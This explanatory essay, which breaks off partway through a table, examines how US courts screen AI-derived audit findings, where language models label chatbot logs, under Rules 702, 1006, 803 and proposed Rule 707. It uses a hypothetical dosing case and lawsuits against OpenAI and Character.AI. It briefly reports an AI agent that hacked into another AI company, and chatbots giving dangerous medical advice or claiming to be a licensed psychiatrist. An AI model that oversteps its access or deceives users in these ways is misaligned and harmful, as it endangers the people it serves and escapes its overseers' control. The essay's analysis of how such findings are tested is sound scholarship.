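# Screening AI-derived audit findings under Daubert, Rule 702 and proposed Rule 707

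## What an AI-derived audit finding is and why its reliability is disputed

An AI-derived audit finding is a statement about an AI system's behavior that a language model produced, wholly or largely, by reading logs or incident reports. Logs are the system's records of its inputs, outputs and actions. Incident reports are accounts that people write after something goes wrong. A company might use such a finding to learn how often its chatbot breaks the company's rules, and a regulator might use one to prove in court that the chatbot breaks them.

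One person working full-time would need more than eight years to read a million conversations at one minute each. A language model can process them in days or less, and using one is often the only affordable way to review them all.

Lawsuits that depend on such records have begun. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that at least eight states sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under their consumer protection laws in October 2026. Florida had filed a suit in June. It is still unclear whether US courts and agencies can tell a reliable finding of this kind from an unreliable one.

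### Language models, logs and incident reports

A language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting the numbers inside it (its parameters) until it predicts well how a text continues. They then train it further to give answers that people find useful. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a conversation window, but the same model can also read a conversation that someone else had and state whether the replies broke a rule. In an audit, the language model that reads the records is the auditing model, and the AI system whose behaviour they describe is the audited system. One company may have built both.

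A chatbot's log typically holds the user's messages, the replies, the times and the version of the model that answered. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes ChatGPT as organising its work into conversations and saving what users provide, partly to continue the conversation and partly to train the chatbot. Later versions of ChatGPT can also search the web, analyse uploaded files and operate computer interfaces, so a log may contain actions as well as words. It will not contain what the user did after closing the window, unless the user later mentioned it to the chatbot.

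Incident reports have a different weakness. A company, user, journalist or official writes one after the event, usually for a purpose, and chooses what to include. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's court petition against OpenAI cites parents who say their teenage son died from a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe. A reader with only the petition has the state's summary of the parents' account of the chat.

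### A running example

Suppose a state attorney general sues a chatbot company over its published medical dosing policy, which limits what its chatbot may tell people about how much of a drug to take. The attorney general claims that the company promised the chatbot would follow this policy and that the chatbot did not. As evidence, the attorney general offers the findings of a language model that read one million stored conversations and checked each for a breach of the policy. The attorney general is the proponent of this evidence, the party offering it, and the company is the opponent.

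The case is invented, but it closely resembles real allegations. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a private suit in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure drug that was keeping her alive.

### From log to finding

People make choices at every step between the stored conversations and the sentence a lawyer reads out in court.

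They begin by selecting records. The million conversations might be all those from one month, a random sample from three years, or every conversation that mentions a drug by name, and a breach rate from one of these sets is weak evidence of the rate in the others. Florida's lawyers list ChatGPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.5, including releases in March and April 2026, so a year of "ChatGPT logs" covers several systems. All of the October allegations may predate August, when OpenAI released a version for teenagers, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026).

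Companies' own figures have the same weakness. OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, but Laura Zimmerman of the watchdog group Common Sense Media questioned whether the company knows which of its users are teenagers. If it doesn't, the average describes a different group of people.

Next, someone writes a prompt that turns the published policy, which was written for the public, into a question that a model can answer about each conversation. The prompt writer decides, sometimes without noticing, whether it counts as a breach if the chatbot repeats the dose printed on the packet, gives a dose for a dog, or gives a number followed by advice to ask a pharmacist. A small change of wording can change whether a great many conversations count as breaches.

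The auditing model then processes the prompt and one conversation at a time, and produces a label, such as "breach" or "no breach", or a short summary. It may add a confidence score or a sentence of explanation. The model generates all of this as text. A well-written explanation can still be inaccurate about how the model arrived at the label, and a second run over the same conversation may produce a different label.

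Finally, the labels become a count, a classification or an account of cause. The lawsuit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long exchanges with ChatGPT, shows how much can depend on this step. The complaint relies on scores that OpenAI's own moderation system assigned during the conversations. They did not come from a later audit, but the counts are calculated in the same way. The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, with 181 scoring above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*. The same scores can therefore yield a count of 377, 181 or 23, depending on the threshold. More than half of the flagged messages did not score above 50%, though they may still have been about self-harm. Determining which count is most accurate would require reference labels, which are answers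 for the same messages, usually from trained human readers, that the system's results can be checked against.

### Four kinds of finding

This process produces one of four claims, which differ enough that good evidence for one can be nearly worthless for another.

One type of audit finding is that a particular conversation broke a policy. For example, in its suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, Pennsylvania alleges that a bot named "Emilie" claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2026). If a language model had found that conversation, the model's reliability would hardly matter, because a judge could read the exchange and decide. The model may mistake a line of fiction for a statement of fact, or misread the policy, but the other side can point to the mistake in the text.

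The count of about 5,000 conversations with breaches is only as reliable as the method behind it, because nobody in the courtroom will read all the conversations. The model can miss breaches and flag harmless conversations. These errors can cancel out, so the count may be roughly right even if many of the labels are wrong. In the dosing case, the more worrying possibility is that most labels are right but the count is far too high. If real breaches are rare, a small rate of false alarms across a million conversations can produce more flags than there are breaches.

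Quoting examples doesn't solve this problem. Florida's lawyers cite a review of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and illustrate it with wildly false statements the chatbot made, including a claim about child adoption systems being used to "breed" future generations. The quotations prove that such replies exist, but not how common they are. To judge that, one would have to know how the 47,000 conversations were chosen and how the reviewers read them.

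An audit can also report a count of zero. OpenAI said in October that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to an incident discovered in July, in which an AI agent hacked into another AI company. That assurance is only as reliable as the review's ability to detect such an incident, so defendants as well as states will face the reliability question.

The finding "this fault caused the incident" is a claim about what would have happened without the fault. A log gives the order of events but doesn't record that. A language model asked to explain an incident will usually produce a fluent explanation whether or not the records support one. The Raine case shows how far two readings of one chat history can differ. The complaint counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as the boy made. OpenAI answered that the chatbot had directed him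 more than 100 times to seek help, and that a full reading of the history shows ChatGPT did not cause his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both counts may be accurate, but neither establishes the cause. OpenAI relies instead on his statements in the chats that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT. In the epilepsy case, a log could establish that ChatGPT wrote the tapering schedule, but it would take medical records and witnesses to establish whether the woman followed it and what else contributed to her death.

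**"These reports show a pattern."** This claim can be unreliable because of the reports themselves, however well the auditing model reads them. People report what alarms them, what a lawyer has taken up or what a newspaper will print, so a rise in reports may mean more harm, more users or more attention. Reports also repeat each other. The drug-combination death in Iowa's petition also appears in the parents' lawsuit and in press coverage, so a model that labels documents one by one could count it three times and overstate the pattern, even if every label is correct.

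### Why people distrust these findings, and why they use them

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence, has spent three years on AI output of all kinds. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) that the basic worry is that the output may be unreliable in ways that are buried in the program and hard to detect. Lawyers normally expose a weak opinion by cross-examining the person who holds it, which they can't do with a program. The committee's draft commentary also lists bias in the underlying data, analytical error, a process nobody can interpret, and "function creep", the use of a tool for purposes its makers did not intend. Function creep is especially relevant to auditing because the auditing model will often be a general-purpose product used for investigation.

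A state that sues a chatbot company has extra difficulty defending AI-derived findings of its own. Florida's lawyers call ChatGPT "shockingly unreliable" and cite a study in which chatbots got around 45% of questions about world events wrong or misrepresented the news. If the same office later offered a count made by a language model, the company would quote those paragraphs to the court. This would be effective in court, but the argument would be fairly weak because answering questions about the news is a different task from checking a conversation against a written policy. The error rate for the second task has to be measured separately.

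There is also a good case for the method. Human reviewers get tired, disagree with one another and let their standards drift over months of reading, whereas an auditing model can apply one prompt to every record. Nobody can cross-examine the model, but the opponent can run it a thousand times, on the same conversation or on altered ones, to see whether the label changes. To do this, the opponent needs the records, the prompt and access to the same version of the model. Some public commenters on the committee's work similarly argued that unbiased validation tests could show an AI tool to be reliable. Validation here means testing the method on material with known answers, under conditions like those in which it will be used.

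Courts have had little experience with these issues. A witness at a committee hearing testified to having searched the case law as of January 2026 and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026).

### The judge as gatekeeper

In an American trial, the judge decides which evidence the factfinder (the jury, or the judge if there is no jury) may consider. Lawyers call this screening gatekeeping. Federal judges screen expert opinion under Rule 702, which essentially requires that the expert use a reliable method and apply it reliably.

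Admissibility is whether the factfinder may consider a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence should count once admitted. Suppose the chatbot company objects that the dosing prompt was ambiguous. If the judge treats this as a question of admissibility, the attorney general must convince the judge that the method was reliable anyway, or the jury never hears the number. If the judge treats it as a question of weight, the jury hears both the number and the company's criticism. Furman says Rule 702 was amended in 2023 because many courts and litigants had been wrongly treating the rule's requirements for admission as questions of weight.

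The party offering evidence must show that the facts making it admissible are more likely true than not. The Supreme Court confirmed this standard, called preponderance of the evidence, in *Bourjaily v. United States* in 1987. The standard is easy to misapply to a statistical method. The judge must decide whether the method is more likely than not reliable, and a model does not meet that test merely by labeling 51% of conversations correctly. A judge can admit the count of dosing breaches without believing it, and the jury can still reject it.

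Screening before admission probably matters more than usual for AI output, because its weight is harder to contest once it is in evidence. The committee acknowledges this difficulty in its draft commentary. An opponent may present an expert, contrary data or examples of inconsistent output from the system, but there may be no witness to question. The committee also suggests that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

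That commentary belongs to proposed Rule 707, a draft federal rule that would apply Rule 702's reliability conditions to AI output offered without an expert. The committee chose not to advance it in May 2026, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. A judge who has to rule on the million conversations before then must use existing rules. Florida and the eight states that sued in October all chose state courts, where the federal rules do not govern.

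## Finding out which evidence rule a finding must pass

No federal rule says that all evidence must be reliable. Daniel Capra, a law professor and the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, makes this point in a memorandum for the committee's May meeting (2026). Some rules test the reliability of particular kinds of evidence, while others require only proof that a document is genuine or proof of who wrote it. The attorney general's claim that about 5,000 of the million conversations breached the dosing policy may therefore face close scrutiny or almost none, depending on how it reaches the jury. The attorney general's lawyers make the initial choice of route, and they have an obvious reason to prefer one with less scrutiny.

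### Calling an expert

The most demanding route is to call an expert, perhaps a statistician, who used the auditing model and testifies to the count. Rule 702 then applies to the model's work as well as the expert's own. Capra reads the recent cases to mean that an expert who can't explain why an AI tool is reliable can't base an opinion on it.

Rule 703 lets an expert rely on inadmissible facts or data if experts in the field would reasonably do so, as a doctor relies on a nurse's notes. The statistician would have a weak argument that the model's labels are data of this kind, because they are the output of the method that Rule 702 requires the judge to examine. Rule 703 is more useful for the material behind the labels, such as users' own accounts of what they took. Even then, the expert may disclose inadmissible material to the jury only if its value in helping them evaluate the opinion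 substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect.

Criminal defendants also have a constitutional right to confront opposing witnesses. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right was violated when an expert told the jury about an absent analyst's testimonial statements. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such statements without disclosing them, though Furman reports that most appear not to allow it.

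### Why the hearsay rule seldom keeps machine output out

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement that someone made outside the courtroom and that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Judges generally exclude it because the other side can't cross-examine the person who made it. The rule usually doesn't exclude a label that a language model produced before the trial, because U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence* define a statement as a person's assertion. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held on this ground that a map pin and coordinates generated by Google Earth were not hearsay. Furman reaches the same conclusion from the purpose of the rule, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This result is a little odd, since being unable to question the model is also a main reason to distrust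 it.

The records that the model reads can contain hearsay. If a user typed "I took eight tablets last night", that is a person's statement, and it is hearsay if the attorney general offers it to prove that the user took them, but not if the attorney general offers it only to show what the chatbot was replying to. The reply came from a machine, and the attorney general needs it only to prove that the chatbot produced those words. A count of policy breaches in chat logs therefore raises few hearsay problems.

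Incident reports raise many more hearsay problems because each one is a person's account, often of what somebody else said, and Rule 805 requires a separate exception for each layer of hearsay. Using a language model to find a pattern in 3,000 reports and summarize them doesn't remove those layers. Human involvement in the audit can also make the hearsay rule apply. If an investigator reads the AI's labels, agrees with them and writes a memo stating that the chatbot breached its policy 5,000 times, the memo is a person's statement.

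### Authentic output can still be wrong

Every exhibit needs authentication, which means evidence that it is what its proponent claims it is. Under Rule 901(a), the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the exhibit genuine. Rule 702 is stricter, because the judge must personally conclude that the method is more likely than not reliable. For the dosing count, authentication might require only showing that a spreadsheet holds the labels that a particular model produced from these conversations on a particular day. The spreadsheet could pass that test even if half the labels were wrong.

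An investigator who ran the model without understanding it could describe running it and present its output, but could not vouch for the labels, because Rule 701 bars lay witnesses from offering opinions that depend on specialized knowledge. Furman's example of such a witness is someone who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program. Rule 702 does not clearly apply to this evidence, and proposed Rule 707 is meant to fill that gap.

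*United States v. Gafford* (2025), a stolen-mail case, shows how little foundation a lay witness may need to provide. A woman mailed herself an Apple AirTag tracker and traced it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but she had tested it by mailing something to her brother, and it had arrived. The appeals court accepted her testimony as a sufficient foundation. Capra comments that this foundation is sufficient only under the low standard for authentication. A test run is decent evidence that a tracker works, because anyone can check whether a parcel is where the tracker shows it. But an investigator who checked one conversation out of a million and agreed with its label would learn almost nothing about the rest.

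One authentication rule, Rule 901(b)(9), does mention accuracy. It lets a party authenticate an item with evidence "describing a process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result". Since 2017, Rule 902(13) has allowed a qualified person to show this in a written certificate, with advance notice to the other side, so that nobody has to testify (see *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* in *Judicature*). According to the official note to Rule 902(13), the other side can still object that the information is unreliable. But it needs a rule to base that objection on, and Rule 702 may not provide one if there is no expert witness.

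*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, reports only 19 federal opinions that dealt with authentication under the accuracy provision, based on a search of two legal databases for opinions issued between January 1, 2020 and April 1, 2026. Twelve were in civil cases and seven in criminal ones. The evidence was admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19. The proponent had used the provision in only two of the 19. More often, the court identified it as a suitable method (ten cases) or the opponent cited it (eight), often to argue that the proponent should have used it. Proponents who didn't rely on it still succeeded in ten of 17 cases. The usual alternative was testimony from a witness with knowledge, which 13 of the opinions mentioned.

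Nineteen opinions are too few to predict how AI-derived findings would fare, especially since the databases omit many rulings and only one of the cases allegedly involved AI. The essay is more useful for showing that the word "accurate" sometimes leads judges to test reliability. In the case that allegedly involved AI, *United States v. Gogic* (2025), the government offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages in a drug trafficking prosecution. The judge refused to admit them based on the government's certificate because it did "nothing to establish the origins or reliability of" the information. A Mississippi judge rejected certificates for data from a UPS truck because they didn't address the system's accuracy. In *Loma Deli Grocery Corp. v. United States* (2021), a New York judge suggested that authenticating an algorithm's output would require an expert report, though authenticating the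 underlying data would not.

The distinction in *Loma Deli* suits AI audits well, because the stored conversations are data and the labels are an algorithm's output. But the chatbot company can't count on a judge to draw that distinction. *Gogic* may not be a safe precedent either, even though the court screened out doubtful evidence, because Capra thinks it arguably erred by treating a question of reliability as one of authenticity.

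### Calling the count a summary

The attorney general could also present the count as a summary. Rule 1006 allows a summary, chart or calculation to prove the content of records that are too voluminous to examine conveniently in court, and a million conversations qualify. The records must be admissible, and the proponent must let the other parties examine or copy them. This safeguard would let the company compare the labels with the text, although it would probably need its own language model to check a million conversations.

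Whether Rule 1006 applies depends on what the auditing model did. A count of conversations containing the word "ibuprofen" reports the content of the records, and anyone who repeats it should get the same number. Deciding whether a reply breached the dosing policy takes interpretation, and 5,000 such decisions look more like an expert's opinion than a summary. The company's best response is probably that the count of breaches must satisfy Rule 702 even if the attorney general calls it a summary. Rule 1006 doesn't mention error rates, so a judge who accepts that the exhibit is a summary may never ask about them.

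### Findings that companies and agencies have already made

A chatbot company may monitor conversations as they happen and store the results before any lawsuit begins. It might later offer those results to show that breaches were rare. The business records exception to the hearsay rule, Rule 803(6), covers records that a business makes regularly and at about the time of the events, using information from someone with knowledge. Once the company shows that its records meet these conditions, the attorney general must show that their source or method of preparation indicates a lack of trustworthiness. A high error rate would be a good argument for this, but the attorney general would first have to find out what the error rate was.

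Monitoring software fits this exception awkwardly because a program is not obviously "someone with knowledge". If the software's output isn't a person's statement, it needs no hearsay exception, and the company may only have to authenticate it. The exception is unlikely to cover a one-off audit that either side commissioned for the lawsuit, because such an audit is not a record of regular business.

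Rule 803(8) gives government reports similar treatment. In civil cases, it covers factual findings from a legally authorized investigation unless the opponent shows a lack of trustworthiness. The Supreme Court read "factual findings" broadly in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988), which concerned a Navy investigator's report that pilot error was the most probable cause of a training plane's crash. The Court held that opinions and conclusions in such reports are admissible if they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy.

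Suppose a federal regulator had a language model read the chatbot's logs and reported that a fault in the chatbot caused several overdoses. The parents of a victim could offer that report in their own lawsuit without calling whoever ran the model. The textbook section *Public Records* says the exception rests partly on an assumption that officials perform their duties properly. That assumption doesn't help much here, because a conscientious official can still rely on an inaccurate model. The official notes to the rule suggest considering the investigation's timeliness, the investigator's skill, possible bias and whether there was a hearing. Error rates aren't among these factors, but the list is not exclusive, and the company could argue that a report is untrustworthy if it relies on an untested model.

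A company's own statements get the lightest check. Under Rule 801(d)(2), a statement is not hearsay if a party offers it against an opponent who made or adopted it, or whose employee made it about a matter within the scope of the job. The rule doesn't require the statement to be trustworthy. If a safety manager at the chatbot company emailed colleagues that an internal audit had found 5,000 breaches, the attorney general could use the email without showing that the audit was reliable. The company could tell the jury that the audit was a rough experiment, but that would only bear on how much weight the jury gives the email. The company couldn't use the same rule to offer its own reassuring audit, which gives companies some reason not to write down bad results.

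The judge's one remaining general power is to exclude evidence under Rule 403 if its tendency to mislead or unfairly prejudice the jury substantially outweighs its probative value. This is a poor substitute for a reliability test because the "substantially" requirement favors admission.

### Stages with little or no screening

All these rules govern evidence, and a lawsuit can proceed for a long time before a judge has to decide whether any evidence is admissible. A complaint contains only allegations, and a judge deciding whether to dismiss the case generally assumes they are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal claim. Lawyers need a reasonable basis for their allegations, but they don't have to validate a classifier first.

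Matthew and Maria Raine's *First Amended Complaint* relies on the 377 flagged messages and their confidence scores, and alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. It cites OpenAI's documentation for the claim that the Moderation API, which produced the scores, can detect self-harm content with "up to 99.8% accuracy". Two paragraphs later, it alleges that the tool gave a score of 0% to the last image Adam Raine uploaded, a photograph of a noose. An expert who relied on the scores would have to explain that miss, but the complaint can use the flags as evidence that OpenAI knew about the danger and the 0% score as evidence that its system failed.

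How the family's lawyers obtained the scores could determine which rule applies, but the paragraphs reporting the scores leave this out. If OpenAI stored the scores at the time, they are its own records, and the family could offer them to show what the company had been warned about, even if some warnings were false alarms. If the lawyers ran the messages through the tool after Adam's death, the scores are a new analysis. They would not be direct evidence of what OpenAI knew, and the family would probably need an expert to present them.

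Such figures can circulate for a long time before a judge examines them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February a judge agreed to coordinate 12 of these suits and put them on hold until the court assigned a trial judge. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that by July there were about two dozen suits over suicide and self-harm, and that plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years.

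Courts are also lenient about evidence when someone needs an urgent order. In *University of Texas v. Camenisch* (1981), the Supreme Court observed that judges customarily decide preliminary injunctions with less formal procedures and less complete evidence than at trial. This leniency comes mainly from case law, because preliminary injunctions aren't on the evidence rules' list of exempt proceedings, which includes sentencing and grand juries. Judges allow it because these orders are needed quickly. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a California judge who, about a week after a woman sued, ordered OpenAI to keep her ex-boyfriend's account locked. If the attorney general sought an order that quickly, the audited company might have to change its chatbot before anyone had measured the auditing model's error rate.

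Private plaintiffs who want to sue on behalf of a large group must win class certification by showing, among other things, that the members' claims have enough in common. An AI-derived finding could be their main evidence, and the federal appeals courts differ on how closely judges must examine evidence at this stage. In *American Honda Motor Co. v. Allen* (2010), the Seventh Circuit required a full ruling on reliability when a challenged expert's evidence is critical to certification. The Eighth Circuit approved a more limited inquiry in *In re Zurn Pex Plumbing Products Liability Litigation* (2011). The Ninth Circuit went further in *Sali v. Corona Regional Medical Center* (2018), holding that a judge may not reject evidence at this stage merely because it would be inadmissible at trial.

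If the parties settle, the court may never rule on the finding. A judge has to approve a class settlement as fair, but can do so without deciding whether the count was right. A company may pay because of a number it could have kept from the jury, if fighting it would cost more or bring worse publicity.

### The routes compared

The table assumes a civil case in federal court. Many states have similar rules, but they don't always apply them in the same way.

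| Route | Rule | Who must show what | Does the judge examine error rates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who relies on the auditing model | 702, 703 | The proponent must show that the method is more likely than not reliable and reliably applied | Usually |
| Lay witness who ran the tool | 701, 901 | The proponent must give a jury enough evidence to find that the output is what it appears to be | Rarely |
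| Certified machine record | 901(b)(9), 902(13) | The proponent must give notice and a qualified person's certificate that the system produces an accurate result | Sometimes; judges differ on what "accurate" requires |
| Summary of voluminous records | 1006 | The proponent must show that the records are admissible and too voluminous for court, and make them available | Not unless the judge treats the summary as an opinion |
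| Company's monitoring output as a business record | 803(6) | The proponent must show regular, timely record-keeping; the opponent must then show a lack of trustworthiness | Only if the opponent raises them |
| Agency's investigative report | 803(8) | The proponent must show that the findings come from an authorized investigation; the opponent must then show a lack of trustworthiness | Only if the opponent raises them |
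| Company's internal audit used against it | 801(d)(2) | The proponent must show that the company or its employee made the statement, or that the company adopted it | No |

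## The existing test: Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

If the attorney general calls a statistician to present the count of 5,000 breaches and the chatbot company objects, the judge must apply Rule 702. The present text, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), lets a qualified expert give an opinion only if the proponent shows that four things are more likely than not true:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the factfinder;
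- (b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it is "the product of reliable principles and methods";
- (d) the opinion reflects "a reliable application" of those methods to the facts of the case.

The attorney general should easily meet condition (a), because no juror can read a million conversations. The parties will mostly argue over the other three conditions. The company has to object, since a judge need not make any finding about reliability unless someone does.

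### From general acceptance to reliability

In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique had not won general acceptance among scientists in the field. Federal and state courts widely adopted this general-acceptance test. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, a court applying *Frye* could essentially count how many scientists in the relevant field accepted the technique.

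The Supreme Court changed this for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that mothers had taken during pregnancy, caused birth defects. The trial judge had excluded their expert evidence because scientists did not generally accept animal studies, chemical structure analysis and reanalyzed epidemiological data as ways of proving cause. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance is not the only test and that judges must decide for themselves whether a method is reliable. It suggested five things to consider, now called the Daubert factors:

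- whether anyone has tested the technique, or could;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate;
- whether standards and controls govern its use;
- how far the field accepts it.

The list of Daubert factors is open-ended, and a method can do badly on one factor and still pass. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part, objected that the ruling would require judges to become "amateur scientists".

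When the case went back to the appeals court, the plaintiffs lost again. Their experts had done the research for the lawsuit, and nobody had peer reviewed it. The court allowed such research but wanted objective evidence that the experts had followed scientific practice, such as a published article or a professional association's policy. The attorney general will need similar evidence, because someone on the state's side will have written the dosing prompt for the lawsuit.

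*General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) concerned experts who attributed a man's lung cancer partly to industrial chemicals (PCBs). The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion if there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion, and need not accept a link that rests only on the expert's word. In the dosing case, the gap between reliable labels and the conclusion that the chatbot breached the policy about 5,000 times would be small, but the gap would be very large if the expert concluded that about 5,000 people took a dangerous dose, because the logs don't record what people took.

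*Joiner* also held that appeals courts review these rulings only for abuse of discretion, with the same deference whether the trial judge admitted or excluded the evidence. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same auditing method and both be upheld on appeal, so early rulings on AI-derived findings may help later litigants less than they would hope in predicting how their own judge will rule.

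In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), which concerned a tire-failure analyst, the Supreme Court extended the judge's screening duty to technical and experience-based experts. The judge may use the Daubert factors where they suit the field, and must check that the expert is as rigorous in court as practitioners are in their ordinary work. The attorney general therefore can't avoid scrutiny by replacing the statistician with a veteran content moderator who says the labels look right. The Advisory Committee wrote in its note that a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how that experience leads to the conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for the opinion.

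A 2000 amendment wrote these decisions into Rule 702 as what are now conditions (b), (c) and (d).

### What changed in December 2023

Even before 2023, the proponent had to prove reliability by a preponderance of the evidence. But *Daubert* recommended cross-examination for attacking "shaky but admissible evidence", and some judges took this to mean that they should admit shaky opinions and let the jury decide how much weight to give them. The 2023 amendment put the burden of proof into the text of the rule. Under the committee's note, criticisms of an expert's factual basis or application of the method become questions of weight for the jury only after the judge has found that the requirement being challenged is more likely than not met.

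In May 2026 Furman's committee voted unanimously to seek public comment on adding the same standard of proof to Rule 104(a), which governs admissibility rulings generally. The change would clarify the burden for other rules, but it wouldn't add a reliability test to rules that have none.

The amendment also changed condition (d), which used to require that the expert had applied the method reliably and now requires that the expert's opinion reflect a reliable application. The change matters when an expert does careful work and then overstates the results. If the statistician's tests support a range of 3,000 to 8,000 breaches, the judge should not let the statistician tell the jury that there were exactly 5,000.

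This part of the amendment grew out of concern about forensic science. Judicature's *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* recounts how Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic testimony for a presidential advisory council, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as an excuse to attach a long note on reliability. The committee could not, because its notes may only explain real changes to a rule. Under the eventual note, forensic experts should avoid claims of absolute certainty if their method is subjective, and judges should, where possible, receive an estimate of its error rate. That advice is about forensic experts, such as those who compare features of two items, but the company can argue that it applies equally well to a language model's labels, because they also depend on judgment and jurors can't judge their reliability for themselves.

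### How appeals courts have applied the rule since

The clearest recent statement of the burden is in the Ninth Circuit's *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025). Peter Engilis blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, listed the possible causes and ruled out the others one by one. He ruled out obesity because a fact sheet of unclear origin listed Engilis as not obese, but medical records showed a body mass index above 30, the threshold for obesity. At the hearing, the oncologist admitted he couldn't say whether Engilis was obese, then argued that obesity does not cause this cancer, citing an article he had found on Google the night before.

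The appeals court upheld the exclusion of the expert's opinion, which ended the case because Engilis had no other evidence of cause. It held that Rule 702 contains no presumption in favor of admission, although several of its earlier decisions had referred to a "liberal thrust" toward admitting experts. It also held that the judge must look at what the expert considered and disclosed in the written report. If a statistician submits a report without testing the auditing model, then runs a quick test when the company objects, the test may come too late.

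In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the Federal Circuit rejected damages testimony that rested on a false factual premise. The expert testified that three companies had agreed to pay EcoFactor a particular rate for each thermostat they sold, and that Google should pay the same. The licenses showed only that EcoFactor thought the rate reasonable, and two of them stated that the payment was not based on sales. EcoFactor's chief executive had testified that the payments were calculated from the rate, but neither he nor anyone else at the company had seen the sales figures. The jury awarded about $20 million. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages because the expert lacked sufficient facts for his claim, and it refused to consider supporting evidence in the record that he had not relied on. The trial judge had given no reasons for admitting the expert, and the court added that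 this alone may be an abuse of discretion.

Eight months later, a panel of the same court, the Federal Circuit, was much more forgiving in *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies* (2026). A surgeon accused DePuy of inducing other surgeons to infringe his patents on a spinal technique. His survey expert sent about 4,000 invitations, did not select participants at random, and received 164 completed surveys. Another expert used the results to estimate at least 610,000 infringing operations. The trial judge excluded the survey during the trial, criticizing the sample, the wording of the questions and the lack of a pretest.

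The panel reversed by two votes to one, holding that these flaws affected only the survey's weight. It objected in particular that the judge had found them by consulting general reference manuals and questioning the witness himself, without evidence that a survey specialist would consider them serious enough to make the results unreliable. Judge Prost dissented, saying the judge had been right to exclude the testimony. The full court declined to rehear the case in June 2026, according to *Barry v. DePuy Synthes Companies* (2026), a case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that had supported DePuy's request.

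*Barry* is the attorney general's best precedent, because logs are often an imperfect sample too. It can be reconciled with *EcoFactor*, but only narrowly. The thermostat expert in *EcoFactor* asserted a fact that his own documents contradicted, whereas the survey expert in *Barry* made debatable choices and defended them. So if the statistician testifies that the logs cover every version of the chatbot and the timestamps show otherwise, the judge should exclude any opinion that depends on that claim. Exclusion is less likely if the logs merely leave out a few months. Either way, the company needs its own expert to explain how much the missing months could change the count, rather than relying on the judge to spot the problem.

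The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, the Virginias and the Carolinas, also seems reluctant to exclude experts over the facts they rely on. In *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corporation* (2025), a divided panel reversed the exclusion of an expert in a suit over a cancer-causing gas that a West Virginia plant emitted. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the panel criticized the trial judge for reaching too far into the facts underlying the expert's opinions, because those facts affected the weight of the testimony, not its admissibility.

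The plant's owners, Union Carbide and Covestro, asked the Supreme Court to review the case. In their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), they argued that the First and Fourth Circuits always treat challenges to an expert's factual basis as questions of weight, while the Fifth, Sixth, Eighth, Ninth and Federal Circuits first require the judge to find the basis sufficient. This is the losing side's description, and *Barry* does not fit easily with how it classifies the Federal Circuit. The Supreme Court declined the case in May 2026, so whatever disagreement exists will continue. For now, a company objecting to the records behind an AI-derived finding probably has a better chance of keeping it from a jury in California than in Virginia.

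### Applying the conditions and factors to the dosing count

The table turns each condition and factor into a question that the company's lawyers could ask the statistician.

| Condition or factor | Question about the count of 5,000 breaches |
|---|---|
| 702(a): help to the factfinder | Does the case depend on how many conversations breached the policy, or only on whether some did? |
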